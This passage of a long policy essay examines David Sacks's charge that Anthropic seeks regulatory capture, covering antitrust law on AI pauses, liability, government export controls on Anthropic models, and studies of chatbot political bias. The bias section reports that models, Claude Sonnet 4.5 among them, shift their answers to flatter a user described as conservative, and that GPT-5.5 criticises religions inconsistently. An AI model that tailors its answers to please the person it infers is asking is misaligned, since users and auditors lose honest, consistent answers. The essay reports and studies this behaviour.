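Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, Sacks's co-host on *All-In*, said Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Sacks replied by the next day. According to Constantin, he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He said that since they were building the most advanced AI, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was for them to "agree not to build it". If they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

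This reply was clever because it asked Anthropic to prove its sincerity at its own expense. A company that really fears the next model can decline to train it. People who share few of Sacks's politics also supported the reply. In the liberal Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

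### What antitrust law allows

Sacks's advice has a legal problem, though, if he meant it literally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, argues that courts could treat a formal pause this way, because it is "in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products".

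Safety might not be much of a defence. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that guessed wrong could owe its victims three times their losses. State attorneys general could also sue even if the federal government chose not to.

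The features that would make a pause work also make it look more like a conspiracy. Suppose several laboratories agree that if one company's model fails a dangerous-capability test, that company will stop work and the others will stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. To trust one another, they would need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, which a prosecutor would also look for. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but competitors can carry on when one stops.

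The companies can lawfully slow down on their own, as Sacks said, but an agreement among them to do so would probably be illegal. OpenAI paused some training on its own for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but that doesn't show that a company would stop for a year while its competitors kept going.

Amodei may have asked for less than Sacks implied. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his essay as saying that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions", which isn't a request to suspend antitrust law. But informal government help wouldn't protect the companies much. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by arguing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A binding slowdown would need some change in the law, so Sacks was right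 about where the request would lead.

Felstead would prefer Congress to order frontier developers to stop when their models cross danger thresholds. A company that obeys such an order isn't conspiring with its competitors. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. His earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), looked at milder forms of cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing, which could also make competitors nervous about antitrust. An exemption for those would be much harder to use to form a cartel, because companies that compare safety tests can still compete to release better products.

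Sacks also attacked METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had named as a suitable monitor. He said it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If that is right, METR would be a poor choice to judge Anthropic's competitors. The political scientist Dave Karpf had nearly the opposite worry. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. METR has no power over Anthropic or its competitors, so its monitoring would become a tool of capture only if a law made its approval compulsory.

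### What liability can deter

Sacks would rely on product liability instead. He told the companies to stop demanding an approval process that "supersedes" it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state lawsuits claiming that the device was unsafe. If an AI law worked the same way, a leading company that passed a test could be safer from lawsuits than it is today.

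The Patriot Post similarly argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. The columnist, Erick Erickson, disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the piece and had concluded that Anthropic's conduct looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. A chatbot can be prompted to argue for many positions, so Claude's authorship doesn't make the argument any stronger. Anthropic's record is better than the column suggests, since in April it opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability.

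Liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to pay. Suppose a $50 million safety measure would make a $10 billion accident one percentage point less likely, reducing the expected damage by $100 million. A company certain to pay for the accident would buy the safety measure. If victims had only a 30% chance of winning in court, the measure would save the company $30 million on average, less than its cost.

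A small company has even less reason to spend money on safety. A startup with $200 million can't lose more than that, however much damage its model does, so reducing the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves it only $2 million. Liability is therefore easy on startups partly because they couldn't pay for most of the harm they might cause. This helps them compete, but it gives them too little reason to prevent accidents if their models are as dangerous as Anthropic's.

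Liability should work well for ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because the victim knows who made the agent and the company can pay. Liability would work much less well if a criminal used a model to make a biological weapon. The victims might not be able to prove which model had helped, a court might hold only the criminal responsible, and compensation would not undo an epidemic.

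Europe will soon try a stronger version of Sacks's idea. From 9 December 2026, EU rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, Constantin reported. A victim will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU is combining this liability with direct regulation of large AI models under its AI Act, although Constantin presents the liability rules as Europe reaching the same conclusion as Sacks.

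### The government stops Anthropic first

The Trump administration was improvising an approval system while Sacks and Amodei argued about what one might do. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, two days after Amodei had called for the power to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its two best models.

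Officials had learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, according to the newsletter *AI #173*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he refused. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making "a bad decision". Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology, but Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell who was foreign.

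More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, and agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak exposed little new. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June, at the government's request.

Federal officials stopped Anthropic from selling its best products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had captured federal AI policy. One official told Politico that a company can't "tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out of it. Anthropic's warnings therefore hurt the company itself, which it would have tried to avoid if its strategy were purely cynical.

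But the episode also supports some of what Sacks feared about approval. The stoppage lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's annualized sales still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. A startup with one model and a few months of cash might not have recovered. An approval system can therefore disrupt the largest company first and still leave it better placed than its smaller competitors.

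The government's discretion was at least as worrying as the delay. Fortune (2026) described two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had openly quarrelled with the administration, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to the president's super PAC. This does not prove favouritism, since the government also held back OpenAI's model, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without published standards. Amodei's June proposal had called for safeguards against this. Sacks opposed a DMV but defended the decision to restrict Fable, even though that process had less predictable rules than a DMV, which tells applicants what its driving test covers.

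The arrangement became more permanent but not much clearer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued in October that the voluntary framework amounted to licensing in practice. A month later, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Small companies have the most to lose from this secrecy, because large ones can call the White House to find out what officials want.

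### The Accord and the bills

Trump at first dismissed the call for a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with the industry. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

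All six companies in the Accord are enormous, so it doesn't burden startups, and it includes Meta, whose interests often conflict with Anthropic's. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, pose more risk. If the six companies help write them and Congress later applies them to everyone, smaller developers could have to follow rules designed around their largest competitors' budgets.

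*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the system Sacks fears, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less burdensome for companies but could give the regulator more room to decide case by case.

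The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, combines ideas from both sides of the argument. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would largely remove the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying a law. Those limits would protect Anthropic if they slowed every developer equally, but Anthropic would lose its lead if they applied only to the leading companies.

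## Is there a "woke" agenda?

When Sacks wrote that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, he could have meant that Claude leans left, that the state laws Anthropic supports would push AI models to the left, or that Anthropic is on the Democrats' side. Claude does lean somewhat left, as nearly every chatbot does, and Anthropic has many ties to Democrats. But the "backdoor" accusation depends on the claim about the laws, and almost nothing in them supports it.

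### How to measure a model's politics

A model is politically biased if it consistently treats one side's views, politicians or requests better than the other's. One slanted answer is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently when asked again.

The oldest way to look for bias is to give the model a political questionnaire and score its answers like a person's. This is easy, but few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. Researchers can also ask the model for the same help on both sides of an issue, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one against, and compare the results. Or they can show the model's answers to ordinary people and ask which way the answers lean.

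A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it could be even-handed in its help, writing equally good essays for both parties, but still show bias in its opinions by recommending the Democrat whenever someone asks how to vote.

### The two studies Amodei cited

In his October 2025 statement, Amodei relied on two outside studies to deny that Claude was unusually biased. The first came from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, ranked 20 chatbots by combining four measures:

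- how closely a model's wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress (Democrats say "gun violence" more often, Republicans "illegal immigrants")
- whether its policy recommendations leaned left or right
- how warmly it wrote about left-wing and right-wing public figures, 290 in all
- its scores on three political quizzes, each taken ten times

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model at the time, ranked sixth least biased. Grok ranked second, OpenAI's GPT-4o 17th and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash last. Amodei said Claude was less biased than models from "most of the other major providers", which is fair if you compare the companies' main models. But Google, xAI, Mistral and Meta each had at least one model, mostly small ones, that ranked as less biased than Claude.

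A ranking also doesn't measure how biased each model is. Rozado found that even the six best-ranked models leaned moderately left. Some of that lean may come from his method, since he acknowledged that phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. His study supports Amodei's claim that Claude wasn't uniquely biased, but it doesn't show that Claude was neutral. Amodei didn't claim that it was, and he conceded that no model is balanced in every reply.

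*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the second study, in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the answers. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in those of seven companies.

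OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, and xAI's came second. Harrison gives no figure for Anthropic, but its models can't have had the strongest slant, which is most of what Amodei needed to show. The same results mean that Republicans thought Claude leaned left.

Readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one, so their perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

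The result for xAI is the most useful for judging Sacks's accusation. Elon Musk has said loudly that he wants Grok to be free of woke ideas. But when Hall's team repeated the study in late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning model of all. So a model can lean left even if its owner wants the opposite. Rozado found that models lean much less before companies train them to hold conversations, which suggests that this training adds much of the slant. He was cautious about this conclusion because models without that training often write incoherently and are hard to score.

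### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic published its own test on 13 November 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the White House budget office had until 20 November to tell agencies how to buy AI that met Trump's standards of neutrality. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to want a good score that week.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, for example an argument for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one for the Republicans'. An AI grader judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scored badly.

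Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Sonnet refused only 3% of requests and Opus only 5%, so they did not get their scores by declining to talk about politics.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could have favored Anthropic's own models. Anthropic checked some of the results with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic had seen between people doing a similar task. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted vague answers that Claude marked down, so Llama's low score partly reflects a strict grader.

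Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, which included directions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, though Gemini still scored higher than Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) called both companies' work serious but objected that each had used its own model as the judge. Hall's team had found that AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted. Hall disclosed that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which has fought Anthropic over state laws, but his objection is reasonable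 regardless of these ties.

Anthropic's test also can't detect bias in a model's opinions if the model helps both sides equally, and it may now be too easy. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, which leaves little room to tell a good model from a slightly better one.

### Tests of newer models

The Washington Post got far worse results in June 2026 when it tested how often six chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

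| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Left-only answers in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

The two tests used different models and measured different things, but they ranked the four companies in the same order. Claude came third in both, close to Grok. This evidence makes it hard to call Claude especially woke, but Google's result shows that Anthropic could do better.

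The Post's figures probably overstate the slant. It told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Some of its questions were odd tests of conservatism, such as whether America should conquer new territory for resources. In a later rerun, 38% of Claude's answers gave only the left's side with the Post's instructions, compared with 9% without them. But an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Under stricter grading, and without the questions on fringe positions, about 30% of Claude's answers still showed some preference for the left.

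A model's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on opinion-poll questions. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when an added sentence said the user was a conservative Republican. Saying the user was a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far.

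Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. With no hint about the user, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, apparently because they associated a list of multiple-choice questions with an academic. This kind of flattery is a different flaw from the one Sacks described, since a company that wanted to convert conservatives would not build a model that agrees with users once they say they are conservative.

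How left-leaning a model appears also depends on the country and the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that 66 models looked centre-left on a Swiss voting questionnaire but moved to the centre on questions from Swiss referendums, which spell out the trade-offs. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, in which Claude and four other models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and only Grok stood out. This would not reassure Sacks much, because the Swedish middle is well to the left of the American one on issues such as healthcare.

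Some bias is too subtle for most of these tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) compared the rhetoric models used about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique. No leading model scored above 47.4% for consistent rhetoric. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessor had come top of Anthropic's test, scored 40.5%.

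Phan and several of the other researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored California's SB 1047. They also trained a small model to treat the two sides more consistently. This is some evidence against the idea that AI safety groups are trying to covertly introduce left-wing views into AI, since this group is researching how to remove them.

### What the laws require

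In July 2025, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell a left-wing chatbot to other customers.

The order's idea of neutrality is contested. Axios pointed out that the order defines bias partly by the government's own position on disputed issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order's list of objectionable concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". An answer that there is some evidence of systemic racism in American housing could be accurate and still look biased to an official applying the order.

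Sacks and his allies usually cite Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a state law that would make AI woke. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI played a large part in decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It counted an unlawful "impact" on a protected group as discrimination, even if nobody intended it. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump claimed that Colorado's might force models to "produce false results".

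Suppose a bank's lending model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants, because the black applicants have lower incomes on average. A bank that feared a lawsuit might adjust the model to rate some applicants as safer than the data indicate. Sacks has argued that developers would build such adjustments into their models, and that this would bring back woke AI.

The argument is plausible but overstated. Colorado's law covered only "unlawful" differences, so it did not require equal approval rates. Under existing discrimination law, a bank can generally defend a gap if it has a sound business reason and no fairer way to achieve the same thing. The law also mostly excluded general chatbots, unless someone used them to make one of these decisions.

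Two details do help Sacks's case. The law exempted AI that companies used solely to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants. And a chatbot qualified for the law's chatbot exclusion only if its terms of use banned "discriminatory or harmful" content, which could have encouraged developers to make their models more cautious about race and sex.

But there is no public sign that Anthropic supported Colorado's law. The governor signed it in May 2024, two months before Anthropic's first prominent intervention in a state bill. The law never took effect, because Colorado replaced it in May 2026.

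California's SB 53, which Anthropic did support, has no rule about a model's opinions. Its duties concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could meet them and still sell a chatbot that consistently praised Trump. The ban on misleading statements applies to what the developer says about those risks. The closest the law comes to woke language is in a separate part about a possible public computing cluster, which should support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That part instructs a state planning group and places no duties on private developers.

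Anthropic's June 2026 plan for federal testing is similar. A hostile regulator could perhaps interpret one of the plan's four dangers, loss of control, very broadly, but that would be an odd way to make chatbots left-wing.

Sacks has a better argument if he meant Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. 404 Media took his post to refer to both that and SB 53. The moratorium would probably have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law, so by opposing it Anthropic helped keep laws like Colorado's possible. But 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, and they presumably weren't trying to bring in woke AI. Anthropic's leaked federal bill would also leave state civil rights laws alone, so even if Congress passed the bill, another state could still copy Colorado's law. Someone could object to the bill for that reason, but it falls well short of showing that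 Anthropic has a woke agenda.

### Anthropic's politics

Sacks's evidence that Anthropic leans towards the Democrats is fairly good. Amodei called Trump a "feudal warlord" and supported Harris. Former Biden officials joined the company in 2025, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan, who had been the White House's AI adviser, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. Sacks's March 2026 post about these hires drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

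Anthropic has since announced a more striking hire, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar worked in the Clinton and Obama administrations, and a Democratic governor appointed him to California's Supreme Court. He also co-led the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53. There is no evidence that a job at Anthropic influenced that advice, but hires like this give people good reason to be suspicious.

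Anthropic also has links to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety causes, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor, took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of Biden's biggest donors in 2020, though he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the main effective altruist grant-maker and now works at Anthropic.

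These links are better evidence of why Anthropic worries about AI than of its views on race or gender. Effective altruists are mostly on the left, but their best-known causes are malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI, and many left-wing writers dislike the movement.

Anthropic also has Republican ties. Its national security advisory council includes Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri, and Patrick Shanahan, who was acting defense secretary in Trump's first term. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff during that term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. The company probably recruited them partly because it needed allies in Washington. Its hiring of Biden's officials might also have a practical explanation, since few other people had worked on AI policy in government.

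The federal contracts and Amodei's praise for the AI Action Plan are weaker evidence. OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar defence agreements in June and July 2025, and companies usually sell to a government regardless of what their executives think of the president.

Most of Anthropic's leaders may well vote Democratic, but when the company's policies and party sympathies conflict, it seems to choose its allies by their position on AI. It helped weaken SB 1047, a Democrat's bill. On chip exports, it sided with two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. After Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group's first advertisements backed two Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn.

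The administration has also started to use "woke" in a dispute over who decides how the government may use Claude, which has nothing to do with Claude's political opinions or with state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and, as MRC Free Speech America reported, ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

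## What each side stands to gain

Sacks accused Anthropic of having a strategy, which is a claim about motive, and his critics have answered with claims about his own motives. These claims can't establish what a law does. SB 53 would cost a startup the same amount regardless of why its supporters lobbied for it.

Motives matter partly because Sacks's original charge included intent, so it could fail on that point alone. Both sides also make claims that outsiders can't check, for example about how dangerous an unreleased model is. Those claims deserve less trust when the speaker gains from being believed.

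### What Anthropic has gained

Anthropic's caution has won it some customers. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI signed a contract that let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Kahn reported that many people then dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude, even though OpenAI's contract noted that current law and policy did not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

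The refusal also impressed researchers at competing companies, which is valuable because such researchers are scarce and in high demand. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic when it sued the government. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a right-leaning group that supports AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic might alienate its own staff if it softened its position.

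Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain less of its success than it appears to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on selling to businesses. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers kept paying premium prices despite a backlash over Claude's cost and restrictions, so at least some of them bought Claude in spite of Anthropic's caution.

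Anthropic has a commercial reason to look principled, but this motive fits poorly with regulatory capture. Anthropic stands out as the careful company only while its competitors are less careful. A law that made OpenAI and Google follow the same safety practices would reduce that advantage. A company that cared only about its reputation might prefer to publish its own safety plans and let everyone else do as they liked.

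### The Pentagon dispute

The quarrel with the Pentagon has been much more expensive. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

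Hegseth then had his department designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it thinks could expose it to threats like spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

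Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless" and found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports one of Lin's better arguments, that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which it presumably would not have done if it really feared sabotage.

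A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

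Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company suing over its losses has good reason to give a high estimate. The Pentagon agreement was worth $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of the annual revenue rate Anthropic had reached by August. If the losses run to billions, most of them must come from other customers, such as defence contractors that became afraid to use Claude.

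The harm from the wider hostility is harder to measure. The White House left Amodei out of a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025, and Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing the following April. The June export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash", including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company still expects to continue its advocacy.

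Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the prospectus also warned that the Pentagon fight could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list nearly everything that might go wrong in a prospectus because investors can sue over risks they leave out. The list is therefore better evidence that Anthropic knew its positions might hurt its business than that the worst harms will happen.

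### Why antagonise the government?

In October 2025, Anthropic's behaviour already looked odd for a company seeking favourable federal rules, and the Pentagon dispute made it look odder. Refusing the Pentagon's terms did not obviously help get a safety law passed. OpenAI backed the Illinois safety law and also signed the Pentagon's contract, so Anthropic could have asked for regulation without this fight.

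In an angry message to employees that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump" and because the company had supported AI regulation, among other reasons. He later apologised for the tone. The message is somewhat better evidence of what he believed than a press release would be, because he didn't write it for Sacks or the public. But he was writing to staff who had joined partly for the company's principles, so he had reason to describe the quarrel as a matter of principle.

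The best reply for Sacks's side is that Anthropic is betting on the states, or on Congress and a later administration. Democrats govern the three states with frontier safety laws, and a fight with Trump doesn't hurt a company there. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Congress can pass a law that lasts for decades.

An example with invented numbers shows how the quarrel could pay off for Anthropic. Suppose it costs the company $2 billion a year for three years, or $6 billion in all, and the company hopes for a federal law that would add $1 billion a year to its profits for twenty years. Ignoring interest, a one-in-three chance of getting that law would be worth about $6.7 billion, slightly more than the quarrel cost.

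The bet makes sense only if the law is very valuable. SB 53 could hardly be worth $1 billion a year to Anthropic, because its largest competitors can easily afford to comply. A federal approval system might be worth that much if it delayed newcomers for long enough. The calculation also depends on the quarrel being necessary to get the law, when Anthropic could have lobbied for it without quarreling. Sacks would need to explain what the company gained from the quarrel itself, and the most plausible answer is goodwill among Democrats who may hold power later.

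Anthropic has also tried to repair its relationship with the Trump administration. After the Pentagon dispute it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm known for helping clients deal with Trump's circle, and in June it let executives other than Amodei lead the talks over export controls. These steps suggest that Anthropic still hopes to work with the administration, although it may only want to limit the damage until the administration leaves office.

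Public shareholders who want Anthropic to have better relations with the White House can sell their shares, but they won't be able to force a change. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that stockholders decide, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. The founders can therefore keep making sacrifices for a principle, or in the hope of a friendlier government later.

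### Sacks's investments

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (30 November 2025) examined Sacks's financial disclosures and found that he held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft Ventures. At least 449 were in AI-linked companies that his policies could help.

The count of 449 is broad. The official paperwork classed 438 of those companies as software or hardware makers, but the Times included them because they advertised AI products, offered AI services or had AI in their names. By late 2025 it was hard to find a software company that didn't advertise AI, so the count reflects how many technology companies Sacks owned more than a special bet on AI. But companies that don't build models can also gain from light rules on them, so the official classification doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

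Sacks could keep these stakes because the White House gave him two ethics waivers in March 2025. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but a waiver allows it if the interest is too small to influence them. According to the waivers, his remaining investments were not "so substantial" as to affect his service, and he and his firm were giving up stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said he had sold, or started to sell, more than 99% of the holdings that might raise a concern.

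Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). His public filings didn't give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates he sold the others, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he had profited.

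Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, called the Times's account of one "false". He said on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments at a substantial cost to his wealth, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in those he kept. The sales count in his favour, since giving up a stake in xAI during an AI boom is a real sacrifice. But he could still gain from policies that help the hundreds of investments he kept.

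Sacks's investments give him little reason to oppose SB 53. Most of the companies he has invested in are probably software firms that build on other companies' models, and the law puts no duties on them. They would gain more from the removal of state laws on hiring, chatbots and discrimination, and from cheap open-weight models that they could use in place of Claude. Sacks has argued for both, and his financial interests fit those positions better than they fit his claim that Anthropic's safety rules crush startups.

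He may also have had a stake in xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Craft Ventures' *David Sacks* lists him as a partner and names SpaceX among his early investments. SpaceX now owns xAI, so if he kept any SpaceX shares, he has a financial interest in xAI even though he said he was giving up his direct stake.

### The charge that Sacks is the captured official

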